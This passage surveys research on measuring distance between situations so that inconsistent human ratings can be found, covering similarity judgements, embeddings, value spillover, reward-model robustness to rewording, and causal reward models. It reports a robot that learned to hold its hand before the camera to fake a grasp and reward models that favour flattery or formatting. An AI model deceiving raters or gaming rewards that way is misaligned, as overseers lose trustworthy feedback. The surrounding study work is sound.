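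Their theory treats teaching as communication over a noisy line. The teacher describes a new object by answering questions of the form "is it closer to this or to that?", and the student places it on their own map. If the two maps disagree on a share *ε* of such questions, the number of answers the student needs grows by a factor of

1 / (1 + *ε* log₂ *ε* + (1 − *ε*) log₂(1 − *ε*)).

The factor is 1.9 when they disagree on a tenth of the questions and 5.3 when they disagree on a quarter. When they disagree on half, the answers carry no information. Above half, the factor falls again, because a student who knows that most answers are backwards can reverse them. The theory therefore predicts a U-shaped relationship, with students at very high or very low alignment learning fastest.

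Sucholutsky and Griffiths compared 491 vision models with over 425,000 human similarity judgements and found a U-shaped relationship between alignment with people and performance. On a set of photographs that most models misclassify, the five models closest to people by one measure of alignment were right 60% of the time, the middle five 10%, and the five furthest from people 31%. The theory explains the results for the least aligned models less convincingly, since a model can rank low among the 491 without having its similarities backwards. Alignment predicted about 20% of the variation in how well models learned from one example per category. It predicted less for pictures unlike the ones used to measure it, and least for handwritten digits. They conclude that human alignment is often sufficient for learning from little data, but not necessary.

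Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, went beyond measuring correlation and changed the models. They trained one model to imitate people's odd-one-out choices, used it to label a great many new triplets of images, and then trained other vision models on those labels. Before this training, one model placed lizards near plants and fruits with a similar colour, texture or background. Afterwards it placed them near other animals, so a single picture of a lizard became a better example of "animal". Learning from one example per category improved in 32 of 40 comparisons.

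That is the best evidence that using human similarity judgements improves generalization. But it concerns categories such as pet breeds and flower types, and which category a picture belongs to doesn't depend on anyone's values.

### Seeing the situation as the person sees it

Sharing a person's sense of similarity also helps an observer infer their preferences from their behaviour. In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) describe a woman, Alice, who prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only through a building. She doesn't realise the building is unlocked, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows the way will conclude that she prefers fast food.

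The standard method, inverse reinforcement learning, infers the rewards that would make a person's behaviour sensible given how the world really works. It mistakenly assumes that the person acts on an accurate picture of the world. Rane and colleagues instead infer the rewards together with the person's simplified picture. They also give a limit on how much the standard method can lose, which grows with the mismatch between that picture and the real world, and with *γ*/(1 − *γ*)², where *γ* is the weight on each further step into the future. This factor is 90 when *γ* is 0.9 and 9,900 when it is 0.99.

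In their hardest test, a simulated walker reached its preferred goal in only one of three mazes, because it treated the shortcuts in the other two as walls. The joint method correctly inferred what the walker preferred, as did 70% of 100 human participants, while the standard method was confidently wrong. People's answers correlated at 0.97 with the joint method and 0.76 with the standard one, but this is very weak evidence because it covers just four scenarios. *Concept Alignment* (2024), a later position paper from an overlapping group, argues that AI systems in general need to share people's concepts before they can share their values.

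The choice of distance affects the result of the spike test. Suppose Alice goes to the bakery in one part of town and to the restaurant in another with almost the same street plan. Her preference seems to jump if the distance compares street plans, but if it compares the routes she believes are open, the two parts of town are far apart and there is no error to find.

Robotics researchers have tried to get at this directly. Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, argue that robots should learn what people pay attention to as a goal in its own right, rather than hope to pick it up along the way. In a related study, Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SIRL*, showed people three movements of a robot arm and asked which two were most alike. Training then adjusts a map of movements to reduce

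max(*d*(*A*, *P*) − *d*(*A*, *N*) + *α*, 0),

where *A* and *P* are the two movements the person picked, *N* is the one left over and *α* is a safety margin. The penalty disappears once *A* is closer to *P* than to *N* by at least the margin. The *d* here is a squared distance, which breaks the triangle inequality (for points at 0, 1 and 2 on a line, the squares are 1, 1 and 4), so the spike test would have to use its square root.

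In the arm simulation, 2,037 numbers described each movement, but only four features mattered, such as the distance to a laptop. A hundred answers were too few to help, but with 1,000, the map recovered the features better than the alternatives and led to better predictions of preferences. Surprisingly, networks trained on preferences often did worse than an untrained, random network. The researchers think these networks learned features that merely correlated with the preferred movements. If so, this is a good reason to collect similarity judgements separately from ratings.

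The improvement was still significant with ten real users, but much smaller. A map built from nine people's answers worked about as well for the tenth. However, the researchers had told everyone which two features to consider, and some users struggled to decide whether distance from the table or from the laptop mattered more. Bobu, Liu and colleagues concede that the questions may not be entirely independent of preferences.

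In more recent work, people correct robots in words. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), a user might tell a robot not to spill coffee on a laptop. A language model then adds the laptop to the features the robot considers, broadens it to all electronics and drops features that no longer matter. On a scale where 1 is the best possible behaviour, the method scored between 0.91 and 1.00 in seven simple navigation tasks. Twelve people used it to teach a simulated arm preferences that the researchers had chosen, and rated it above an earlier method at understanding what they meant. The language model now uses its common sense to decide that a phone is like a laptop, and the researchers say that this fails for personal or counterintuitive preferences. If a spike test used the same common sense to measure distance, a person with unusual but sincere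 tastes could look like a faulty rater.

### What happens when a rating is wrong

None of these studies used human similarity judgements to find wrong ratings. In their simulations, Wynn and colleagues corrupted the similarity table and left the ratings accurate, apart from noise that averages out. In the human study, they treated the average of 20 people's ratings as the truth.

*Representational Alignment Supports Effective Teaching* (Sucholutsky, Collins and colleagues, 2024) came closest to studying faulty feedback. A machine teacher knew the categories of items on a grid and revealed one example of each to a human student, whose own grid might be arranged differently. The researchers varied how well the two grids matched (their alignment) and how many of the teacher's labels were wrong. Across 480 participants, a teacher with 40% of its labels wrong and an alignment of 0.8 did about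 as well as a faultless teacher with an alignment of 0.3. But the students could not tell how reliable the teacher was, and they were not asked to identify the wrong labels.

A learner can tolerate rating errors on average without catching individual ones, and good similarities can spread a mistaken rating as easily as a correct one. In the earlier example, if someone accidentally rates stealing candy at +2 instead of −2, the correct similarities change the prediction for the new theft from −1.2 to +0.4, so the learner expects it to be mildly good. To catch the error, the spike test would have to detect that +2 for candy is inconsistent with −1 for a coin.

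A researcher could try the spike test on Wynn and colleagues' data by overwriting a few of the ratings, running the test with the human similarity table and counting how many of the false ratings it caught. Nobody seems to have done this. The results on new actions are somewhat encouraging, because the learners could succeed only if similar actions tended to have similar values. But the spike test works only if this holds for nearly every close pair, and the list of 50 actions contains some difficult pairs. For example, one action is to stop bringing wine to a friend's game nights because he is a recovering alcoholic, and another is to stop colouring with your son because he lost his crayons. Both end a shared pleasure for a stated reason, but most people would presumably approve of only the first.

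## The case for distances learned by neural networks

Collecting similarity judgements from people takes a lot of work because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of items. An embedding model needs to process each text only once, and a computer can then calculate the distance between any two almost instantly. This works for anything people can put into words, including situations that no survey has covered.

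Embeddings also draw on far more human writing than any survey could collect. People often write about what is cruel, fair or disgusting, and about which cases resemble which. A network that has learned to predict this writing has presumably learned much of how people group situations. The language models that Wynn and colleagues tested matched people's similarity judgements only loosely. But those judgements are themselves an imperfect guide to people's values, so a distance could differ from them and still reflect the values well.

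### Descriptions and activations

The simplest learned distance comes from giving written descriptions to an embedding model. Another comes from a language model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally as it reads or writes. In both cases the usual way to compare two lists, *a* and *b*, is cosine similarity:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the lists item by item and adds up the results. Dividing by the lengths of the lists makes only their directions matter. The answer is 1 for lists that point the same way, 0 for lists at right angles and −1 for lists that point in opposite directions.

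As an invented example, suppose a model has only three activations, where a real one has thousands. They average (10, 4, 3) when the model writes honest answers and (10, 4, 0) when it writes tactful ones. The cosine similarity is 116 / (11.2 × 10.8), or 0.96, so honesty and tact look almost identical. The similarity comes mostly from the first activation, which averages 10 for both kinds of answer, perhaps because they are all in fluent English.

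Researchers often remove what the answers share by subtracting the average for answers that go against the value. If dishonest answers average (10, 1, −1), honesty becomes (0, 3, 4). If tactless answers average (10, 0, 3), tact becomes (0, 4, −3). The similarity between honesty and tact is now 0. The two values can therefore be nearly the same or unrelated in the same network, depending on what the researcher subtracts.

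The spike test also needs a true distance, and subtracting the cosine from 1 doesn't give one. For three lists pointing at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, the subtraction gives 0.29 for each neighbouring pair and 1 for the outer pair, which breaks the triangle inequality. The formula that turns a kernel into a distance also works with the cosine as the similarity, and gives 0.77, 0.77 and 1.41 for the same pairs.

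### Predicting how training on one value affects others

If a learned distance captures something real about values, it should predict how training a model on one value affects the others. For example, training a model to be more honest might also make it blunter or less willing to flatter. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) measured this spillover for 66 values from Anthropic's constitution for its AI model Claude, such as giving honest feedback on creative work and not preaching.

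They trained copies of four open models on one value at a time, using two methods. One used 4,000 pairs of answers in which one answer followed the value more closely, and the other used 5,000 example answers that followed it. They compared the results for 49 values with enough data for both methods. They then tested every copy on all 66 values, using 11,188 scenarios in which two values called for different actions. Another language model scored how well each response followed each value.

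Let *a* be a model's score on some other value before training, and *a*′ its score afterwards. If the score rises, the spillover is

(*a*′ − *a*) / (1 − *a*),

which is the share of the possible improvement that the model achieved. If the score falls, the bottom of the fraction is *a* instead. A model that goes from 0.60 to 0.70 has a spillover of 0.25, and one that goes from 0.60 to 0.45 has a spillover of −0.25.

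Liu and colleagues then checked whether values with more similar representations had more spillover between them. Similarity between written descriptions had a rank correlation of just 0.05 with spillover, while the best measures based on activations reached 0.45. No symmetric measure could have scored above 0.89, because training on honesty may affect tact more than training on tact affects honesty, and a symmetric measure has to give both the same number. This high ceiling suggests that direction matters fairly little, as it does in people's similarity ratings.

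Part of the difference came from the text, not the network. The embedding model that failed on descriptions did much better when the researchers gave it example answers for and against each value, though still not as well as activations. Descriptions can probably mislead when they share a topic. For instance, two of the 66 values concern politics: keeping quiet about personal opinions on contested topics, and stating politically sensitive facts even when they are inconvenient. These sound related, but a model could easily learn one without the other. To compare situations, it would probably be better to embed what people say and do in them than to embed a short summary.

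Activations also helped predict whether a model would return to its values after an answer that went against them. The researchers trained a separate model on each of 64 sets of six values. They then inserted such an answer into the conversation, as if the model had written it, and checked the model's next reply. Models returned to their values more often when the six values had similar activations, with a correlation of 0.43. The correlation for similarity between descriptions was 0.12, which could easily be chance.

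This is good evidence that activations contain information about values that descriptions leave out. But a correlation of 0.45 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the rankings, so predictions for individual pairs will often be wrong. The distances are also between *values*, whereas the spike test requires distances between *situations*. The distance between honesty and tact doesn't show whether two pieces of medical advice are nearly the same. A researcher could record a model's activations while it reads each piece of advice, but Liu and colleagues didn't test whether people's ratings vary smoothly over that kind of distance.

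These distances predicted how models change, not what people value. If a rater mistakenly rewards flattery about a bad poem, such a distance might help predict which other behaviours will get worse, but it wouldn't show that the rating was a mistake.

The distances seem fairly consistent across networks, so a designer could expect roughly the same ones from a different model. Across the four models and two training methods, the tables of similarities between values had an average correlation of 0.84 with one another, and the tables of spillover had an average correlation of 0.76. However, these models probably learned from much of the same text, so they may also share its mistakes.

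### Where models place moral concepts

Other researchers have used moral foundations theory, from psychology, to study how models arrange moral concepts. The theory divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. It traditionally groups care with fairness, because both protect individuals, and groups the other three because they hold communities together.

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models from four families. To get a direction for each moral foundation, they used about 200 short scenarios and subtracted the average activations for contrasting scenarios, much as in the example of honesty and tact. They then fed the models Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation, and measured how far apart the posts for different foundations fell along these directions.

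The models grouped the foundations differently from the traditional scheme. In 12 of the 14 models, fairness was closer to authority than to care. Sanctity stood apart from the other foundations in 12 models, and loyalty and authority nearly coincided in all 14. In one version of Llama, authority was 0.07 from loyalty but 0.82 from sanctity. The researchers measured each pair at the network layer where it was furthest apart, so other layers would separate loyalty from authority even less.

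The result of the spike test depends on how the distance between situations is measured. Someone might admire a person who stands by a friend and feel nothing for a person who obeys a boss. If the distance measure places loyalty and authority close together, these sincere ratings will look like an error.

That doesn't show that the theory is right and the models are wrong. Yu and colleagues note that the traditional grouping varies between cultures, and they don't treat their results as a test of the theory. They suspect that fairness, loyalty and authority lie close together partly because training rewards compliance. The directions are also fairly imprecise. In the model that separated moral posts best before any training as an assistant, a moral post scored higher than a post about social convention about 66% of the time, where chance is 50%.

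*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) studied three small open models and added a sixth foundation, liberty. For each foundation, it trained a simple classifier to tell moral sentences from matched neutral ones and used the direction that separated them. The six moral directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.26, compared with 0.013 for six non-moral concepts such as tense and topic. The models therefore seem to represent something that the moral concepts share while keeping the concepts distinct. The shared part might be emotion, though, since moral sentences tend to be emotionally charged and the study did not control for this.

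In one layer of one model, fairness was again slightly closer to authority (0.29) than to care (0.26). But sanctity paired with care in 10 of 16 layers, whereas Yu and colleagues usually found it on its own. Reblitz-Richardson found no sign of the traditional grouping either, but the test was too weak to rule it out. There are only ten ways to split six concepts into two groups of three, so even a perfect match would have had a one in ten chance of being a coincidence.

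A control experiment in the same study shows how much the method matters. The figure of 0.013 for non-moral concepts came from comparing each concept with its own matched neutral sentences. When Reblitz-Richardson compared all six with a single shared set of neutral sentences, their average similarity rose to 0.53, so concepts that had looked unrelated now looked twice as similar as the moral ones. A designer who takes a distance from a network still has to make choices like this one, and they can affect the result more than the differences the distance is supposed to measure.

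### Reward models that jump between paraphrases

Reward models offer a more direct test because they use learned representations to score answers. Most start out as language models. If a reward model represents meaning well, it should give almost the same score to two answers with the same meaning but different wording.

Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) tested this in *reWordBench* with 28 ways of altering a question or its answers without changing which answer is better. Some were ordinary paraphrases or typing errors. Others were stranger, such as adding the comment "bad" to every line of a correct program. They measured how often a reward model scored the better of two answers higher, so chance is 50%.

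All ten leading reward models tested got worse when the benchmark items were altered, in many cases falling below chance. In the original maths problems, the correct answer always appeared in a box and the wrong one under a heading. Swapping the two formats reduced one model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%, so it had evidently been relying on the format. Among models of the main type, the one that scored best on the original items lost its lead under 18 of the 28 alterations.

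A reward model's score is usually a weighted sum of the numbers in the network's last layer, so the gap between two texts' scores can't exceed a fixed multiple of the distance between their last-layer numbers. The scores are therefore smooth over the model's own last-layer distance, even when they are wrong. If a paraphrase gets a very different score from the original, the two must be correspondingly far apart in the last layer. A spike test that used this distance could miss the error, which is a general danger with embeddings trained on the feedback itself.

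Newer evidence is mixed. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) still found rewordings that reversed reward models' preferences, although the researchers had searched for such rewordings. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), five reward models were tested on which of two outcomes was better for people. Their accuracy was 42% to 59% with one question template and 69% to 79% with another. The better template also explained the task, so wording alone may not account for the whole gain. By contrast, *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that reward models' preferences were stable under paraphrasing on its own test items. Jumps are evidently common enough to worry about, but their frequency depends heavily on the items and the type of rewording.

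### Training for equal scores

Wu and colleagues tried to remove the jumps by training a reward model to give paraphrases equal scores. They used another language model to paraphrase each answer *y* into a new version *ỹ*, and minimised the average of

(*R*(*x*, *y*) − *s*)² + *α*(*R*(*x*, *y*) − *R*(*x*, *ỹ*))².

Here *x* is the question, *R* is the reward model's score and *s* is the human rating. The first part penalises scores that differ from the rating, and the second penalises any gap between the scores for the answer and its paraphrase. The researchers set *α* to 10, so a one-point gap between paraphrases is penalised ten times as heavily as missing the rating by one point. In effect, this is a smoothness condition that treats the distance between paraphrases as zero.

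The table compares an ordinary reward model with one trained for equal scores. Each cell gives the ordinary model's result first. Accuracies are percentages and drops are percentage points.

| Category | Accuracy on original items | Accuracy on altered items | Drop | Drop for paraphrases alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 → 90.5 | 78.3 → 82.6 | 15.3 → 7.9 | 5.0 → 1.4 |
| Hard chat | 70.6 → 66.4 | 54.1 → 57.7 | 16.6 → 8.7 | 6.6 → 6.4 |
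| Safety | 84.6 → 78.9 | 75.3 → 73.1 | 9.2 → 5.8 | 11.8 → 3.9 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 → 84.9 | 65.9 → 69.1 | 20.7 → 15.8 | 4.9 → 5.5 |

The drop in accuracy from original to altered items shrank in every category, and it nearly halved for hard chat, which contains conversations with subtle differences between answers. But more than half of the improvement in hard chat came from lower accuracy on the original items, which fell by 4.2 points, while accuracy on the altered items rose by 3.6. For safety, accuracy fell on both, and the drop shrank only because accuracy fell more on the original items.

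Adding the paraphrases as extra training examples, with no penalty for unequal scores, had already reduced accuracy on the original hard chat items to 67.5%, so most of the loss came with the paraphrases themselves. One possible reason is that some of them weren't equivalent to the originals. Wu and colleagues checked only a small number by hand and acknowledge that nothing guarantees the meaning stayed the same. In hard chat, a small change in wording can make one answer better than another. Differences in meaning would also explain why the drop for paraphrases alone barely changed in this category.

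An example from *Preference Instability in Reward Models* shows how a paraphrase can go wrong. A user says that getting drunk makes them feel better. The original answer says that alcohol seems to be something the user turns to when stressed. The rewritten answer begins with "Wow" and calls alcohol the user's "go-to for unwinding". The researchers treat the two answers as having the same meaning, but a counsellor might reasonably prefer the more serious one. A reward model that had to score them equally could not reflect that preference.

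The loss may be worth accepting. Wu and colleagues argue that models may have overfitted to the original benchmark, so the altered items could be a better guide to real quality. When they used each reward model to pick the best of 64 answers, or to train a model on the answers it picked, the version trained for equal scores produced better results, winning up to 59% of comparisons. However, a language model judged these comparisons, and it may overlook some flaws itself.

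### The cost of smoothing over the wrong distance

Research on image recognition explains why smoothing can do harm. A classifier is too *sensitive* if it changes its answer when nothing important has changed, and too *invariant* if it keeps its answer when something important has. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) showed that fixing one of these faults can cause the other when the distance is wrong.

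They call a distance *aligned* with people's labels if every image is closer to all the images with its own label than to any image with a different label. Suppose a distance puts a picture of a 3 two units from a picture of a 5, but four units from another 3 shifted slightly to one side. A designer wants the classifier to give the same answer to everything within some radius of the first picture. Any radius large enough to include the shifted 3 also includes the 5, so the classifier would have to call the 5 a 3. With a smaller radius, the classifier may still get the shifted 3 wrong.

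This happens with real classifiers. The researchers turned a handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing only 20 pixels. They also tested a classifier that was mathematically guaranteed to keep giving the correct original label for 87% of test images, however the images were altered within a certain limit. They then altered images within that limit so that people saw a different digit. The classifier agreed with people on only 60% of the images altered by a program and 12% of those altered by hand. The guarantee held, but it covered keeping the original label even when that label no longer matched what people saw.

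Learned embeddings are surely better than counting pixels, but they can fail in the same way. An embedding might put "take 5 mg" close to "take 50 mg", since the sentences differ by one character, and put a longer explanation of the correct dose further away. A reward model that must vary smoothly over this distance can't give the dangerous dose a much lower score than the safe one. The spike test would treat the gap between the two doses' ratings as suspect even when both ratings are correct, just as Ghafouri and colleagues counted some justified gaps as inconsistent because of their embedding.

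Better embeddings will reduce such errors, but Tramèr and colleagues also proved that building a perfectly aligned distance is as hard as solving the original task. Given such a distance and one labelled example of each digit, a program could label any new image correctly by finding the closest example. Likewise, a distance that always put good answers closer to other good answers than to bad ones would already contain the judgements the learner was supposed to get from people.

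The spike test can work with an imperfect learned distance, as long as people check what it finds. If the distance only selects ratings for someone to reread, a bad match between two prompts wastes a few minutes of that person's time. But if a program deletes those ratings automatically, or smooths the reward model over them, it may remove the distinctions that the raters were trying to teach.

Designers can also avoid relying on a general distance by specifying which differences shouldn't matter. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) takes pairs of prompts that ought to be treated alike and trains a language model so that its answers to both earn similar rewards. This limits the smoothing to differences that someone has chosen to ignore. However, the paper acknowledges that the reward model may itself react to those differences, and the method gives no distance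 for unspecified pairs.

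## The case for measuring distance in causal variables

An embedding may put "take 5 mg" next to "take 50 mg" because the sentences look alike, but the patient cares about the dose. One response is for the designer to list the causal variables, such as the dose, and measure distance only in those. Two situations are then close when the things people care about are close, however different the words or pictures are.

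Suppose that the value of a situation depends only on variables *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on, and that changing *c*ₖ by one unit never changes the value by more than *w*ₖ. The distance

*d*(*x*, *y*) = Σ *w*ₖ |*c*ₖ(*x*) − *c*ₖ(*y*)|

then satisfies the smoothness condition automatically. To get from *x* to *y*, change the variables one at a time, and at each step the value moves by no more than that variable's term in the sum. The formula resembles Nosofsky's, but the weights now represent how much each variable matters to the value instead of how much attention it gets. The difficulty is in knowing which variables to include and how much each one matters.

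### Values concern things that people infer

John Wentworth gives the main argument for this approach in his essay *The Pointers Problem* (2020). He imagines an AI that shows a person pictures from possible worlds and asks for a ranking of the worlds. In one world a genocide is happening in a distant country, but the pictures don't show it, so the person ranks that world as highly as a peaceful one. In another, the pictures include news photographs of mass graves, and the person ranks that world low. The AI may conclude that the person objects to genocide only when it is reported in the news.

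Wentworth argues that human values are functions of *latent variables*, which people infer rather than observe directly. A person sees a smile and infers that someone is happy. They value the happiness, and a grimace that looks like a smile doesn't provide it. They also value the actual state of the world, so an AI that tricks them into thinking things are going well hasn't given them what they value. But their ratings can depend only on what they believe, so the ratings will be wrong wherever those beliefs are wrong.

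If this is right, distance between pictures is the wrong measure, and so is distance between the raters' impressions, because both place the world with the hidden genocide close to the peaceful one.

The argument also creates a problem for causal distances, which gives the essay its title. The latent variables belong to a person's mental model of the world, and some of them correspond to nothing real, even though they seem to. A person may value the happiness of ghosts, for example, and it is unclear what an AI should do about that if there are no ghosts. An AI that adopts the person's model will share its mistakes, but an AI with a better model may have no variable for what the person values. Wentworth thinks that at least some variables do have real counterparts. Even an alien could discover the pattern that people call "tree", because examining one tree helps to predict what others are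 like. But he offers no general way to tell which variables correspond to something real, or what they correspond to.

### The robot hand in front of the camera

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simpler example. OpenAI and DeepMind trained programs on people's judgments of which of two short video clips came closer to the goal. A robot that was supposed to grasp objects learned instead to hold its hand between the camera and the object, so that it looked like it was grasping it.

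Suppose people had instead rated each clip from 0 to 10 and been fooled. The table uses invented numbers for three clips: a real grasp, the hand in front of the object, and the hand off to one side.

| Pair of clips, with ratings | Gap in rating | Distance between images | Distance in causal variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real grasp (9) and hand in front (9) | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Real grasp (9) and hand to one side (1) | 8 | 9 | 9 |
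| Hand in front (9) and hand to one side (1) | 8 | 9 | 1 |

With the image distances, no pair breaks the smoothness condition, so the spike test finds nothing. With the causal distances, the last pair breaks it. The hand isn't touching the object in either clip, so the two are close in the variable that matters, but their ratings are 8 apart. Comparing the fake grasp with the real one doesn't help, because the condition allows equal ratings for distant situations. These three clips alone don't show which of the two conflicting ratings is wrong, but a few more failed grasps with low ratings would indicate that it is the rating of the clip with the hand in front.

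With image distances, the test could also treat a correct rating as suspect. If a rater noticed the trick and rated that clip 1, two nearly identical images would have ratings 8 apart.

A program needs to know how far the hand is from the object along the camera's line of sight to calculate the causal distance. A simulator could supply this, but the image alone may not. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth. Although this fix didn't require a distance measure, someone had to realise that the raters lacked information about depth.

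### Crome: altering one attribute at a time

No simulator can supply the causal variables of a written answer. Two recent methods instead try to train reward models to respond only to those variables. Both methods require a choice about which differences between answers matter. A causal distance depends on the same choice, although neither method was designed to produce a distance.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called Crome, which assumes that an answer's true reward depends only on the question and on causal attributes such as factual accuracy. The answer also has spurious attributes, such as length, which correlate with high ratings but don't make it better. There may be a great many spurious attributes, and nobody has to list them.

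1. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, reads a question with two answers and names five attributes that matter for that question. It also lists what would raise or lower each one.
2. Gemini rewrites the answers, changing one attribute at a time. It makes the answer that people preferred worse, or the one they rejected better, and tries to leave everything else alone. The better version becomes the preferred answer in a new training pair.
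3. The researchers take pairs of answers, attach them to an unrelated question and label each pair a tie. Since neither answer is relevant to the new question, differences in length or style should earn nothing.
4. Gemini checks the rewrites, and a filter keeps the pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about.
5. The reward model trains on the original preferences and the new pairs together, about 3.5 times as many pairs as before.

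Let *Δ* be the difference between the scores of two answers. For a pair with a preferred answer, the training penalty is −log *σ*(*Δ*), where *σ*(*Δ*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*Δ*)) turns the difference into the predicted probability that people prefer that answer. For a tie, the penalty is

−½[log *σ*(*Δ*) + log *σ*(−*Δ*)].

The loss for a tied pair is lowest, at 0.69, when the two answers' scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they are two points apart. The published formula for the whole objective has an extra minus sign in front of the term for ties, presumably a misprint. As written, it would reward the model for giving tied answers different scores.

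The table compares Crome with an ordinary reward model and with RRM, an earlier method that adds pairs built from answers to other questions. The figures are the percentages of pairs that models built on Gemma 2 9B ranked correctly.

| Test | Ordinary | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, a standard benchmark | 81.2 | 82.5 | 87.8 |
| Safety items in RewardBench | 77.5 | 74.7 | 87.1 |
| reWordBench, with altered items | 60.0 | 64.7 | 72.7 |
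| New pairs from the original preference data | 74.6 | 75.2 | 74.0 |

Crome did best on reWordBench's altered items, although Srivastava and colleagues had to rebuild the benchmark from its published description. The benefit was smaller with another base model, Qwen2.5-7B, where Crome beat RRM by 1.1 points on RewardBench but did worse on hard chat.

Crome was slightly worse than the ordinary model at predicting the original preferences. It may have lost something the raters cared about, or it may have stopped copying some of their mistakes. Accuracy on the raters' own labels can't distinguish these explanations.

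In one of the published examples, a user asks for a table of two causes of global warming, and Gemini lists accuracy, completeness, clarity, format and conciseness as the attributes that matter. Elsewhere, Srivastava and colleagues give formatting as a typical *spurious* attribute. Both can be right, because this user asked for a table, but a causal distance would then need different variables for different questions. The example also shows how difficult it is to isolate an attribute. Gemini made the answer less clear by deleting the explanation that greenhouse gases trap heat, which also made it less complete. The automatic check passed this rewrite even though it was supposed to reject changes to other attributes.

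### CausalRM: splitting an embedding in two

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents CausalRM, a method that doesn't use a list of attributes. It starts from the embedding *h* that a language model computes for a question and answer. A small network called an encoder turns *h* into two lists of numbers. The 128 numbers in *z*ᶜ are meant to hold the causal features, and the 512 in *z*ⁿᶜ are meant to hold the rest. The predicted reward is a weighted sum of the numbers in *z*ᶜ alone.

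A second predictor, called the adversary, is trained to predict from *z*ⁿᶜ which answer people preferred, while the encoder is trained to make those predictions fail. If this succeeds, *z*ⁿᶜ contains nothing that helps to predict people's preferences.

In simplified notation, the reward model tries to minimise the following total, while the adversary tries to maximise it:

*P* + *λ*₁*K*ᶜ + *λ*₂*E* + *λ*₃*K*ⁿᶜ − *λ*₄*A*

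- *P* is the error in predicting people's preferences from *z*ᶜ.
- *K*ᶜ and *K*ⁿᶜ are penalties that grow with the amount of information in *z*ᶜ and *z*ⁿᶜ. They discourage the encoder from keeping details it doesn't need.
- *E* is the error in reconstructing *h* from the two lists together, which discourages the encoder from simply throwing information away.
- *A* is the adversary's error in predicting preferences from *z*ⁿᶜ. The minus sign means that the reward model benefits when the adversary does badly.

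The *λ*s set how much each term counts. Yang and colleagues used 0.05 for the adversary's term and 0.001 for the others.

The table compares CausalRM with a standard reward model. All figures are percentages.

| Test | Standard | CausalRM |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer ranked higher, maths from new datasets | 83.0 | 85.6 |
| Preferred answer ranked higher, dialogue from new datasets | 59.7 | 62.3 |
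| Problems solved by a model trained on the rewards, familiar maths datasets | 67.8 | 74.0 |
| Problems solved by a model trained on the rewards, new maths datasets | 83.1 | 89.6 |
| Reward falls when a right final answer becomes wrong | 65.0 | 86.1 |
| Reward rises when a wrong final answer becomes right | 63.7 | 86.6 |

The advantage over the best rival method was smaller, at 1.5 points on the familiar maths datasets and 1.1 on the new ones. CausalRM's rewards also hardly varied with the length of a solution. The average reward had a standard deviation of 0.03 across groups of solutions of different lengths, compared with 0.09 and 0.12 for two methods that the researchers had set up to ignore length.

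The last two rows of the table are the best evidence that CausalRM responds to something causal, because only the final answer changed. But the task is maths, where the preferred solution in each pair is the correct one. The label doesn't depend on a rater's taste, so whatever causes the label also causes the value.

A designer could use the straight-line distance between two answers' *z*ᶜ lists as a causal distance. CausalRM's rewards would always be smooth over it, just as an ordinary reward model's scores are smooth over its last layer. Whether it is the right distance for human values depends on what *z*ᶜ contains when the labels come from people.

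### When flattery causes the rating

Yang and colleagues tested CausalRM on dialogue with a stand-in for flattery. In the training data, they added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones. In the test data, they added it to 30% of both. On conversations like those in training, planting the phrase lowered the standard reward model's accuracy by 11.4 points and CausalRM's by 1.7 points.

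However, they added the phrase after people had made their choices, so it can't have influenced them. Real flattery is already there when the rater reads the answer. The arrows in this diagram point from cause to effect:

```
Planted phrase:   quality  →  rating  →  phrase
Real flattery:    quality  →  rating  ←  flattery
```

If raters consistently reward flattery, adding it to an answer and changing nothing else will raise the rating. Flattery is therefore a cause of the rating, just as quality is. The causal diagram does not mark either of them as legitimate.

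Suppose a rating is the sum of an answer's quality and its flattery. A frank review of a business plan has a quality of 6 and no flattery, so it gets a 6. The same review with two points of flattery added gets an 8. If the distance covers every cause of the rating, the reviews are 2 apart and the smoothness condition allows the 2-point gap in ratings. If the distance covers only quality, the reviews are at distance zero and the gap violates the condition.

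The quality-only distance would catch errors that the spike test normally misses, such as a rater's small bonus for long answers. If the distance ignores length, a long answer and a short one of equal quality are at distance zero, so any bonus for length is a violation. The test still couldn't determine whether the business plan review deserves a 6 or an 8, but it would show the designer that something irrelevant is affecting the ratings.

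CausalRM's objective doesn't lead to the quality-only distance, because its *P* and *A* terms both push flattery into *z*ᶜ, the part that is supposed to be causal. Flattery helps to predict ratings, so the *P* term favours keeping it in *z*ᶜ. It would also help the adversary, so the *A* term favours removing it from *z*ⁿᶜ.

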